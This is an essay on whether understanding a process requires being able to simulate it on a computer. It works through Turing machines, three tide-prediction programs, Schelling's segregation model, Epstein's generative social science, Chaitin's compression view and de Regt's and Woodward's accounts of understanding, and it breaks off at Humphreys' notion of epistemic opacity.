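# Does understanding a process require being able to simulate it on a computer? The standard, free choice and the explanation of AI systems

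## What it means to simulate a process, and what the standard says

The simulation standard is the claim that we understand a process only if we can simulate it on a digital computer. A process is anything that unfolds over time, such as a tide, a chemical reaction or a person making up their mind. Simulating it means running a program whose successive states or outputs correspond to those of the process. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether to accept the standard. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how else we could understand the making of free choices. The blog post *From the late Robert Nozick* (2012) reproduces the passage.

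Understanding is more than knowing that something is so. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm notes that someone can know that an eclipse occurred without understanding why it occurred. On a view he traces back at least to Aristotle, such a person lacks knowledge of the cause. In Fordham Now's *Understanding ‘Understanding’*, Grimm also describes understanding as a kind of grasping, a different mental act from believing or assenting, and ties it to the why and the how of things. Understanding usually also involves seeing how things fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding suggests that the Greek word *episteme* is closer to our "understanding" than to our "knowledge" because it stresses how things interconnect.

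"Grasping" is a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about what it means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), report one answer, from the philosopher James Woodward, that to grasp how something works is to be able to answer what-if questions about how a process would have gone if some part or condition had been different. This answer may be incomplete, but it is practical, because we can ask a program's owner what-if questions and see how far the program helps in answering them.

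### "Only if" and "we can"

The words "only if" make simulation a necessary condition, so under the standard nobody understands a process that nobody can simulate. Someone can accept the standard without believing that simulating a process is enough for understanding it, though some people also hold that view (the "if" claim). A working program that baffles everyone who runs it counts against the "if" claim but not against the standard. To refute the standard, a critic has to find a process that somebody understands but nobody can simulate.

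"We can" is harder to pin down, because it has at least three readings.

The existence reading requires only that a program for the process exist, even if nobody has written it, just as there are prime numbers larger than any that anyone has written down. In this sense, a program for predicting the tides existed in the Bronze Age. On this reading, the standard limits what anyone could ever understand but has no bearing on what people understand today.

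On the possession reading, understanding a process requires having the program and being able to run it. Isaac Newton is an apparent counterexample, because he explained in 1687 why most coasts have two high tides a day but had no program for the tides of any harbour. A defender of the standard can reply that Newton only partly understood the tides, or that he had the beginnings of a program, since a program is just a method that a patient clerk could follow with a pencil.

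The grasp reading adds that we must know how the program works and why each part of it is there. This is the most plausible reading as an account of understanding, but grasping how a program works is already a kind of understanding, so the standard would explain one kind of understanding in terms of another. It would still have some content, since it would rule out any understanding that never takes the form of a program.

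### Turing machines and coin tosses

Nozick wrote of simulation by a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows fixed rules step by step. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in 1936. Its memory is a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set. At each step the machine reads one square. The symbol there and the machine's current internal state determine what it writes on the square, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Turing also described a universal machine, which can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine by storing that machine's instructions on its tape and following them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) presents the universal machine as a bare logical model of nearly every modern digital computer. Apart from limits of time and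 memory, simulation on a computer is therefore equivalent to simulation on a Turing machine.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic by rote, and Turing meant his machine as an idealised description of that person's work. Logicians call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be followed by a person with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved mathematically because "effective" is an informal notion. The main evidence for it is that every attempt to define the notion exactly, including Church's very different one, has led to the same class of functions.

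Turing's thesis does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, though people often read it that way. An older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the belief that Turing proved such a result as a myth. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a separate principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *QUANTIZED*, would require only simulation to any desired degree of approximation. He would also count quantum computers, which can simulate quantum processes faster than classical computers but can't simulate any process that a classical computer couldn't simulate in principle. A defender of the standard who also believes that we can understand all of nature needs something like Deutsch's principle.

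Some well-defined tasks are impossible for any Turing machine. For example, no single Turing machine can determine for every Turing machine whether it will eventually stop. Most real numbers also have a decimal expansion that no program can print. This is because we can number all the possible programs (1st, 2nd, 3rd and so on), but there are more real numbers than whole numbers, as Georg Cantor proved in 1874.

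An ordinary Turing machine is deterministic, so the natural model for processes that seem to involve chance is a probabilistic machine, a Turing machine that can also toss coins and whose outputs therefore follow a definite probability distribution. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, shows that the coins don't let a machine compute anything new, provided that their odds are computable, as they are for a fair coin or one that lands heads a third of the time. If a probabilistic machine gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary machine can find that answer by working through the possible sequences of tosses, adding up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer, and stopping when the total for one answer passes one half. This may take extremely long, but the result concerns what is computable,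 not how fast. If the coin's bias were an uncomputable number, a probabilistic machine could work out the digits of that number by tossing the coin repeatedly and measuring the share of heads, which no ordinary machine could do.

Computing a function is nevertheless a different task from sampling from a distribution. A function has one right value for each input, whereas a sampler's outputs can be judged correct or incorrect only by their distribution over many runs. Suppose a uranium atom might decay in the next hour. An ordinary Turing machine can calculate the chance of decay to as many digits as we like, but it prints the same thing every time it starts from the same tape, so it cannot output "decay" with that probability, as a probabilistic machine can. Simulating a random process means matching its probabilities, so a program can be correct even if its atom decays at 3.10 and the real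 one at 3.40.

### Three programs that predict the tide

Two programs can print the same outputs and have very little else in common. Output match means that a program and a process agree in their outputs for given inputs. Mechanism match means that they agree in the parts and steps that produce those outputs. Suppose three people each own a program that takes a date and time and prints the height of the sea at a certain harbour.

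The table program contains years of past measurements. Given a future date, it finds a past day on which the Moon had the same phase and prints the height recorded at the same time of day.

The cosine program follows the method in NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, an explanation by the American government's ocean and weather agency of how it makes its own predictions. The method adds up 37 cosine curves, one for each of the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun that normally affect the tides most. Leaving out some corrections for the year and the starting date, the formula is

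h(t) = H₀ + H₁ cos(a₁t − K₁) + H₂ cos(a₂t − K₂) + …

where h is the height at time t, H₀ is the mean level, and each curve has a speed a, an amplitude H and a phase K. Astronomy supplies the speeds. The amplitudes and phases come from measurements at the harbour, usually by a least-squares fit, as the engineering manual *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II)* notes. NOAA needs at least 30 days of measurements for this, and a full year to observe all 37 curves directly.

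The gravity program starts from the masses and positions of the Moon and the Sun. It computes their pull on the water at each point of the ocean, then computes how the water moves, in short time steps, over a map of the seabed and the coast.

With good data, all three will reproduce the spring-neap cycle, the fortnightly alternation of large tides (springs) and small ones (neaps). The owner of the table can see from its entries that large tides return about every fifteen days, but can't learn from the table why they do.

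The owner of the cosine program can derive the fifteen days. The largest of the curves belongs to the Moon. The Earth turns once in 24 hours, but the Moon meanwhile moves on in the same direction, and a place on the Earth needs another 50 minutes to catch up with it. The lunar curve has two peaks in that time, so its period is half of 24 hours and 50 minutes, or 12.42 hours. The main solar curve has a period of 12.00 hours. When the two peak together, the tide is large. They will peak together again once the solar curve has gained one whole cycle on the lunar one, that is, when

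t/12.00 − t/12.42 = 1

which gives t = (12.00 × 12.42)/0.42, or about 355 hours: 14.8 days. (Coastal Wiki's *Tidal prediction* lists 14.77 days, and the small gap comes from rounding 12.42.) Halfway through the cycle the peaks of one curve meet the troughs of the other, and the tide is small. The fitted amplitudes show by how much. CIRP Wiki's *Constituents 9419750* gives 0.716 metres for the lunar curve and 0.183 metres for the solar curve at one American station. These two curves alone therefore lift high water about 0.90 metres above the mean level at springs and 0.53 metres at neaps.

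This explains the rhythm, but not the fitted numbers. The cosine program doesn't explain why the solar curve at that station is only about a quarter as high as the lunar one, or why the largest tides there come some 20 hours after the new or full moon, as the two phases in the same list (211.0 and 231.7 degrees) imply.

The owner of the gravity program can explain more. The Moon pulls hardest on the near side of the Earth and least on the far side, and this difference stretches the ocean along the line between them, which is why there are two high tides a day instead of one. At new and full moon the Sun stretches the ocean along the same line, so spring tides follow those dates. The stretching force grows with a body's mass and falls with the cube of its distance. The Sun has about 27 million times the mass of the Moon and is about 389 times as far away, so its effect is 27 million divided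 by 389 cubed, or 0.46 of the Moon's. The measured ratio at the station is 0.26. The remaining discrepancy, like the 20-hour delay, depends on how the water responds in a sea of that particular shape and depth, both of which the program includes.

The owners differ even more in which what-if questions they can answer. If the Moon were twice as far away, its stretching force would be an eighth of what it is, and the gravity program can work out the tides that would follow. The table can't be used for this, and the cosine formula contains no distance to change. The owner of the cosine program could delete the lunar curves to see the tides in a world with no Moon, but would have to know from astronomy which curves are lunar. If engineers built a barrier across the mouth of the harbour, the owner of the gravity program could redraw the map, while the other two would have to wait for new measurements.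 Places with short tide records already have a similar problem. According to NOAA's *Tide Predictions User Guide*, they have no fitted constants of their own, and the agency adjusts the high and low tides of a nearby station to suit them.

The gravity program may still not be the best predictor. An error in the map of the seabed will spoil its output, while the fitted cosines capture the effects of the coast without anyone having to know what those effects are. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case with falling objects. Their LOOK-UP system stores observed distances and gets 83% of a test right. Their EQUATION system computes the distance as half of g (the acceleration due to gravity) times the square of the time, ignores the air, and gets 76%. They imagine that one scientist credits LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding because of its score, and another credits EQUATION because it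 represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues say that who is right depends on one's account of understanding. The tide programs support the second scientist's view, at least if understanding means grasping why and how, because the program that better matched the mechanism let its owner explain more.

Mechanism match is a matter of degree. The gravity program tracks blocks of water but ignores molecules, and even the cosine program has the same periods as the motions of the Moon and the Sun. Output match is far easier to achieve. Any process with finitely many possible inputs, and one fixed output for each, has a table program, at least on the existence reading. So if output match is enough for simulation, no such process can fail the standard. A defender who wants the standard to exclude any of these processes has to require more than output match or adopt a stricter reading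 of "we can".

Two questions remain, one for each direction of the conditional. The first is which processes fail the standard, since it matters only if some do. The answer is not obvious, but free choice is the candidate that troubled Nozick. The second is whether meeting the standard is enough for understanding. The owner of the table program has a simulation but can explain almost nothing, and a trained neural network is already a program that anyone with the files can run.

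## The case that understanding a process requires simulating it

Neither question matters much unless there is a good reason to accept the standard. People gave reasons of this kind before there were digital computers. In lectures in Baltimore in 1884, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said that he could understand a thing if he could make a mechanical model of it, and not otherwise. In the 1870s he had designed such a model, a machine of wheels and pulleys that predicted tides by adding up cosine curves, much as the cosine program does. He told the same audience that he couldn't grasp the electromagnetic theory of light because he had no mechanical model of it. Physicists went on to accept that theory without one, so Kelvin's demand was too narrow. Demanding a program instead avoids this mistake, because a program can compute how an electromagnetic field changes from moment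 to moment without a mechanical model.

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard carried the line "What I cannot create, I do not understand." He probably meant that he had to be able to derive a result for himself. By then psychologists had given the idea a more exact form. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how people perform on specified tasks and identify the processes and mechanisms they use. Bartlett (1978), in *A Metatheoretical Basis for Interpretations of Problem-Solving Behavior*, describes their programs as precise theoretical representations of human problem solving. Newell, Shaw and Simon held that a program explains a person's behaviour if it generates that behaviour. Kelvin asserted both this "if" claim and the "only if" claim in Feynman's line, that we understand something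 only if we can create it.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth brought the idea closest to the simulation standard. *Understanding by Teaching (a Computer)* (Rapaport, 2010) quotes at length a 1974 article in which Knuth took the old saying that nobody really understands something until they have taught it to someone else, and changed "someone else" to "a computer". In his Turing Award lecture that year, he defined science as "knowledge which we understand so well that we can teach it to a computer" (quoted in Rhizome's *Computer Programming as an Art*), and he called whatever we don't yet understand that well an art.

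These remarks suggest a general argument. Understanding a process means knowing how each stage leads to the next. Someone who knows this can write it down as exact instructions. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any instructions that a patient clerk could follow. So anyone who understands a process could simulate it, given enough time and memory, and anyone who couldn't must be missing some of the steps. The weakest point is the assumption that people can write down what they know as exact instructions, since they sometimes seem to understand a process qualitatively without being able to calculate anything. Defenders of the standard have mostly argued instead from how programs help the people who write them.

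### Programs expose gaps that prose hides

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum compared programming to writing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage quoted in a blog post by his grandchild Natalie. A writer puts down "because" and then finds that they don't know the reason, or begins a sentence with "obviously" and sees that the matter isn't obvious. Writers can often cover such gaps with eloquence, but eloquence doesn't make a program work. Knuth gave the example of linguists, who thought they understood languages until they tried to explain them to computers. He also remarked that many people who built computer models learned more from setting up the model than from its output.

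The sentence "Cities segregate because people move away when too many of their neighbours are unlike them" sounds like an explanation, but to turn it into a program, someone has to decide which houses count as neighbouring, how many unlike neighbours are too many, who moves first, where they go, and what they do if no empty house would suit them. The economist Thomas Schelling had to make such decisions when he arranged imaginary people along a line and let each care about the four nearest neighbours on either side. People near the ends of the line don't have four neighbours on both sides, so he had to add a separate rule for them in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

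This argument shows that people often understand less than they think and that programming is a good way to find out, but not that it is the only way. A computer also doesn't check whether a decision is right. A programmer who doesn't know who moves first can pick an order at random and the program will run, though anyone who reads it can find the choice and try a different one.

### Running a program shows what the assumptions entail

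Someone who has stated every assumption may still not see what follows from them. Schelling wanted to know how much separation could result from individual choices alone. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order on a line. Each represented a person who wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind, so nobody objected to an evenly mixed neighbourhood. He ran the experiment without a computer and wrote that any reader could repeat it in five minutes. He also used a two-dimensional area, the form in which the model is now best known. LibreTexts' *Schelling's Model* describes a version in which about 10% of the houses on a grid are empty, and a household is content if at least two of the eight surrounding houses contain households like itself.

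A small example shows how the model works. Four red households (R) and four blue ones (B) live on a three-by-three grid of houses, with one house empty (shown as a dot). A household's neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right of it, and it is content if at least half of them share its colour. We read the grid like a page, from the top left, until we reach a discontented household that would be content in the empty house. That household moves there, and we start reading again from the top left.

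```
start    move 1   move 2   move 3   move 4   move 5

R B R    R . R    . R R    R R R    R R R    R R R
B R B    B R B    B R B    B . B    . B B    R B B
R B .    R B B    R B B    R B B    R B B    . B B
```

At the start no household has a neighbour of its own colour. The red household in the top left corner would like to leave, but the empty house has two blue neighbours, so moving there wouldn't help. The blue household beside it moves there, because it would then have two neighbours of its own colour. That leaves an empty house among red households, which suits the red household in the corner, and so on. After five moves everybody is content and the colours have separated. All ten pairs of adjacent households were mixed at the start, and only three are mixed at the end.

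The households' preferences don't entail this result by themselves. In the following arrangement every household has one neighbour of each colour, so everybody is content and nobody moves:

```
R R B
B . B
B R R
```

Someone who checked only which arrangements are stable would find both this one and the separated one. One has to follow the moves to learn which of them a given starting point leads to. Schelling wrote that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results".

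The social scientist Joshua Epstein made a general rule of this. He works with agent-based models, programs that represent every individual separately and let each one act on its own surroundings by simple rules. Many economists explain a social pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody could improve on for themselves by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, objects that this doesn't show how a population could get into the pattern in the first place. To explain it, he argues, one must "grow" it: give a plausible population plausible rules and show that it would reach the pattern in a reasonable time. Write Gx for "someone has grown x" and Ex for "someone has explained x". His rule is then

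∀x (¬Gx → ¬Ex)

or, in words, for every pattern x, if nobody has grown x, nobody has explained x. This is equivalent to ∀x (Ex → Gx), so growing a pattern is a necessary condition for explaining it.

Epstein also argues that every run of such a model is a strict deduction. The starting arrangement serves as the axioms, each step follows from the rules of behaviour, and every later state is a theorem. This holds even for models that involve chance, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives exactly the same run. A single run shows only what follows from one starting point, so modellers can run the program thousands of times to find out what usually happens.

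A simulation that fails to reproduce a process can be as informative as one that succeeds. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) describes the Artificial Anasazi project, in which researchers tried to reproduce the history of the people who lived in Long House Valley, Arizona, from about 800 until they vanished from it around 1300. They reconstructed the valley's water, soil and droughts year by year, and gave the simulated households rules that depended only on this environment. The simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one had, but some simulated households stayed. If the rules were right, the valley could still have supported people, and something besides the environment, perhaps a social institution, contributed to their departure. It would be hard to reach that conclusion by thinking about droughts in general terms.

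Epstein rejects the converse of his rule, ∀x (Gx → Ex), which says that growing a pattern is enough to explain it, because a program can grow the right pattern in an absurd way. Simulated Anasazi might arrive at the real settlement pattern by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, which nobody would accept as an explanation. His other example is a mathematical procedure that draws a very lifelike fern in an order no fern grows in, starting with the tip, then a few outer branches, a piece of root, and more of the tip. Both programs match the output but not the mechanism. Several sets of rules may also produce the same pattern, and researchers then need further evidence, such as psychological experiments, to choose between them. Schelling's model has this problem because, as he pointed out, organised discrimination and differences in income also separate people by colour. He set both aside.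 The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America actually arose.

The rule's strength depends on its wording. In 1999 Epstein's motto was that if you didn't grow a pattern, you didn't explain its *emergence*, and he allowed that an equilibrium proof might explain why a pattern persists. The 2005 version drops the word "emergence", and the critical blog post *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) reads it as a condition on all social explanation. The earlier version is easier to defend, because someone who doesn't know how a segregated neighbourhood formed can still see why nobody leaves it.

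Epstein also argues that a mathematical proof can't always replace a program, because some proofs establish that a thing exists without showing how anything could reach it. Economists can prove, for instance, that the number of equilibria in a certain class of economies is always odd, but the proof gives no method for finding any of them. He would accept a derivation that did go through the steps, even on paper, since he notes that growing a pattern doesn't in principle require a computer. His argument therefore supports the existence reading of the standard better than the possession reading, because if someone has worked out step by step how a pattern arises, a program for it exists, whether or not anyone has written it.

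The rule also doesn't require modellers to grow everything. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, says that a model may assume some of its parts, such as a central bank. The model then doesn't explain those parts, but insisting on growing them too would start an endless regress. Weizenbaum similarly said that understanding is always understanding at some level. An actuary uses mathematical tools without knowing their foundations, much as a programmer calls a ready-made routine without reading it.

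### Program length as a measure of understanding

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin goes further than Epstein. In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), he writes that "we only understand something if we can program it", and he applies this to mathematics and science in general. He treats a theory as a program that outputs the facts it explains, and he considers a theory better if its program is shorter.

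We can make this precise by writing both the program and the facts as strings of 0s and 1s, or bits. The program-size complexity of a string x, usually written K(x) and also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, prints x and stops. A string of a million bits that alternates between 0 and 1 has very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no much shorter program. The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on complexity. As *Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) explains, an interpreter of fixed length can translate between two languages, so a string's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most the length of an interpreter.

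Every string of n bits has a program only slightly longer than n bits that contains the whole string and prints it. Such a program exists whatever the facts are, so having one shows nothing about these facts in particular. Chaitin traces the idea to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even points scattered at random. If we allow equations of any complexity, everything obeys a law, and saying so means nothing. A theory explains the facts only to the extent that it is shorter than they are, which Chaitin sums up in the slogan that understanding is compression.

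Most strings can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Someone who finds a short program for a long string has therefore found a regularity that most strings of that length lack.

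Chaitin's measure gives sensible results for two of the three tide programs. A year of hourly sea levels is 8,760 numbers, and the table program stores them all. The cosine program replaces them with 75 fitted numbers (a mean level, 37 amplitudes and 37 phases), 37 speeds from astronomy and a short formula. But it doesn't reproduce the record exactly, because wind and air pressure also move the sea. Chaitin (2015), in *An Algorithmic God*, requires a theory to reproduce its data "bit for bit without error", so the program must also contain a list of corrections, which counts toward its length.

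The gravity program is a harder case. It contains a map of the seabed, so for a single harbour it is probably much longer than the cosine program, though its owner can explain far more. Chaitin could reasonably reply that it should be judged on the tides of every harbour in the ocean, and that it may well be the shorter program for all of them. But then we have to decide which facts a theory is supposed to explain before we can measure how well anyone understands them.

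There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. Trying every shorter program in turn fails because some of them never stop, and no Turing machine can determine in every case which ones those are. A proof by contradiction shows that every other method fails too. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute the complexity of any string. With perhaps 1,000 more bits of instructions, it could go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is greater than a million bits. But then a program of 11,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a program of any length if we replace a million with a large enough number.

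Proofs in individual cases are rare too. Chaitin showed that a set of axioms containing N bits of information can't prove that any particular program much longer than N bits is the shortest for its output. He remarks in his lecture notes *From Philosophy to Program Size* that "you can almost never determine the complexity of anything". We can still compare the programs we have. If somebody finds a shorter one, our understanding has improved by Chaitin's measure, but we can hardly ever know that it couldn't improve further.

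Chaitin anticipates the objection that people understood things long before there were computers. He agrees, but says they couldn't measure how well they understood them, as we now can by the degree of compression. He adds that programming something forces one to understand it better, just as a child's seemingly stupid question can force an adult to think again. This reply is sensible, but it weakens his claim considerably. If people before Turing understood things without having programs for them, the possession reading is false, and "only if we can program it" has to mean something like "only if our understanding could be made into a program". That leaves the existence reading and a way of ranking theories.

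### Simulation as the only criterion

The philosopher David Chart links understanding and simulation most closely. Chart (2000), in *A Theory of Understanding*, argues that the quality of someone's simulations is our only real criterion for the quality of their understanding. In Chart's summary of the book, to understand part of the world is to be able to simulate it, which means predicting what it will do in many circumstances. People understand it better if their simulations are more accurate and cover more circumstances.

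Chart uses "simulation" to mean something that happens in the mind. In his theory, people simulate the world with mental models, which he imagines as assemblies of small neural networks that turn inputs into outputs. Understanding in this sense doesn't require a computer. The theory supports the simulation standard only if we also assume that a computer could do whatever these mental models do, as it presumably could if they are neural networks.

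Chart judges a model by its whole range of simulations, not by any particular one. This gives him a good answer to the cases that led Epstein to reject the converse of his rule. The blindfolded Anasazi end up in the right places in one history, but if we moved the river or added a drought, they would move as before while real people adapted. The table program also does well until someone asks about a barrier across the harbour or a more distant Moon. On this view, requiring a model to match the mechanism amounts to requiring its output to match over a wider range of conditions. Chart requires nothing further because, he argues, we can test a model only against what we observe, so even our beliefs about the hidden parts of a process are justified only if they improve the simulations.

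### Working programs for things people understand poorly

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought the link between programming and understanding was much looser. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967), he calls it a superstition that nobody can write a program without an extremely clear and precise idea of what it should do and how. He argues that programmers have to be precise about grammar but not about content. A programmer can add a new rule without knowing how the rest of the program works or when the rule will apply. After enough of these patches, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know" what the program will do. Minsky expected that teams would soon write large programs that no member understood as a whole.

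Weizenbaum agreed that people can program what they don't thoroughly understand. He thought they often write programs, as they write essays, to come to understand something. Rapaport suggested in 2010 that computers were bad at speaking and seeing because nobody knows how to teach a first language or teach someone to see. Computers now do both well, but engineers trained them on examples without first working out the instructions.

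Programs that nobody understands don't refute the standard, because they count only against the claim, held by Newell, Shaw and Simon, that being able to simulate a process is enough for understanding it. But Minsky's cases also weaken the argument that programming exposes gaps in understanding, because they show that a program can work while large gaps remain.

Chaitin and Chart might reply that a heavily patched program is long, or that it fails outside the conditions its authors tried, but Minsky has another example that is short and works for every positive number. It computes the square root of a number X by a method he attributes to Newton. The program starts with a guess R, replaces R with the average of R and X/R, and repeats this until R² is within 0.001 of X. For X = 2 and a first guess of 1, the guesses become 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and the program stops. Each step is clear, but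 Minsky says it takes a mathematical analysis to show that the steps lead to the right answer. Until someone has done that analysis, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea".

Suppose we changed the program to divide by three instead of two at each step. A clerk who only follows the instructions could go on forever without learning whether the program will stop. Someone who understands the method can reason that the guesses will settle where R = (R + X/R)/3, which gives R² = X/2, so for a number such as 2 or 10 they never come close to the root and the program never stops. Both people can run the program, but only the second can answer this what-if question. The second person also grasps why the steps work, which the grasp reading includes but program length and accuracy do not measure.

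## The case that understanding is something other than simulation

The person who understands Newton's method can tell, without running the altered program, that it will never stop. Several philosophers of science regard this ability to foresee an outcome without working through every step as the mark of understanding. Feynman, whose blackboard seems to favour the simulation standard, also endorsed a remark by the physicist Paul Dirac, who said that he understood an equation if he could figure out the characteristics of its solution "without actually solving it". Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, calls this the insight view of understanding. A simulation produces the solution even when nobody could have predicted its characteristics.

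### Seeing consequences without calculating

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a theory of scientific understanding in 2005, and de Regt expanded it into a book in 2017. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) repeats its two main criteria. The first is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. The second is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. Intelligibility therefore depends on people's skills as well as on the theory. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt says that Erwin Schrödinger found Werner Heisenberg's quantum theory unintelligible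 because he couldn't picture an atom with it, but Heisenberg disagreed.

De Regt's standard example, summarised in Kitajima's *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Suppose that a gas in a sealed, rigid box consists of a huge number of particles that fly about and bounce off the walls. The pressure is the combined effect of their impacts. Heating the gas makes the particles move faster, so they strike the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise.

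The calculation is not much longer. Take one molecule of mass m that moves back and forth at speed u between two walls a distance L apart. Each impact reverses its motion and gives the wall a push of 2mu. The molecule returns to the same wall every 2L/u seconds, so the average force is 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L. Adding up N molecules that move in all three dimensions, and dividing by the area of the wall, gives the equation in Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases*:

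pV = ⅓Nmc²

Here p is the pressure, V is the volume of the box, and c² is the average of the squared speeds. Doubling every speed makes the pressure four times as high, because each impact is twice as hard and impacts are twice as frequent. Boltzmann's reasoning doesn't by itself give the factor of a third, but it shows why the speed is squared. It also extends to new cases. In a smaller box the trips between walls are shorter, so impacts are more frequent and the pressure is higher.

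A program could track ten thousand simulated molecules, count their impacts and print the pressure. Someone who only read the numbers would learn that pressure rises with temperature, but not why. De Regt thinks scientists need more than the numbers because they have to construct their explanations. A theory doesn't come with instructions for applying it to a particular star or river. Scientists have to decide what to leave out, and they are unlikely to decide well unless they have a feel for what follows from the theory.

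De Regt and colleagues call the test a sufficient condition for intelligibility, not a necessary one, so a scientist who fails it may still understand the theory in some other way. The test is therefore better for identifying people who understand without calculating than for showing that the owner of a program doesn't understand.

They propose to apply the test to models as well as theories, because neuroscientists and biologists often build models with no fundamental theory behind them. A simulation can then be intelligible too. One of their examples is a simulation by Daniel Price and others of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. Astronomers had wondered why some of these events give off visible and ultraviolet light. In the simulation, gas from the star forms a bubble around the black hole, and the bubble's surface is at the right temperature to emit such light. For de Regt and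 colleagues, astronomers understand the light when they can trace this chain of causes. The agreement between the program's output and the observed light makes the explanation plausible, but tracing the chain is a further step.

Some critics find de Regt's theory too demanding and others too lax. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, imagines someone who can follow the explanation of why an aeroplane stays up but is very bad at deriving anything from the theory. This person still seems to understand why it stays up. De Regt could reply that his test requires only qualitative consequences, though Newman doubts that this is enough for theories as complex as aerodynamics.

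*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the opposite complaint, that "just-so stories" might pass. The gas example shows how this could happen. In the eighteenth century many scientists believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, whose particles repelled one another. On this theory, heating a gas added caloric, which increased the repulsion and so raised the pressure. That inference is as easy as Boltzmann's and also needs no calculation, but there is no such fluid, and the ease of the inference did not reveal the error. De Regt also requires agreement with the evidence, and caloric eventually failed that requirement because friction seemed to produce heat without end.

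### What-if questions and the direction of causes

The what-if account provides a better check. Woodward holds that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. The philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski add that people understand a phenomenon better if they can correctly answer a wider range of what-if questions about it. Someone who believed in caloric would answer the question about pressure correctly but get questions about friction wrong.

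Woodward's questions are about interventions, in which someone changes one thing from outside and leaves alone everything else that might affect the result. Interventions can distinguish between programs whose outputs otherwise match the world equally well. Suppose the Sun is at 45 degrees, so a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. One program computes the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the Sun. Another computes the height from the shadow and the angle. Both give correct answers for every flagpole on every sunny day, as long as nobody intervenes.

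If someone saws three metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to seven metres, as the first program predicts. If someone instead leaves the pole intact but shines a lamp on the far end of the shadow, so that only seven metres of it remain, the second program wrongly gives the pole's height as seven metres. No record of undisturbed flagpoles, however long, would have revealed this difference between the programs. The what-if account requires knowing which quantity depends on which, and matching past cases doesn't supply that knowledge.

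De Regt's theory handles this case less well. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of a flagpole. The what-if account avoids this conclusion but has a narrower scope. *Understanding Physics* (2021) quotes Woodward as limiting his account to causal explanations of why particular outcomes or patterns occur. It objects that philosophers have neglected questions such as what gravity or a black hole is. That objection matters less for the simulation standard, which concerns processes.

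Both accounts define understanding by what someone can do, which raises the question of whether an AI system could do the same. De Regt has worked with others on a benchmark that tests AI systems partly with what-if questions, but he told Brain Inspired that he was "still hesitant" to call good performance on it real understanding. That hesitation is hard to reconcile with his theory, which doesn't require any conscious experience of understanding and which the interviewer described as borderline behaviourism. A system with the relevant abilities should count as understanding unless something else is necessary, in which case the theory is also incomplete for people.

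### Computations that nobody can survey

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a different reason to doubt that running a program brings understanding. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that opacity is always relative to somebody, and proposes that an element is relevant if one could cite it to explain another element or the overall output.

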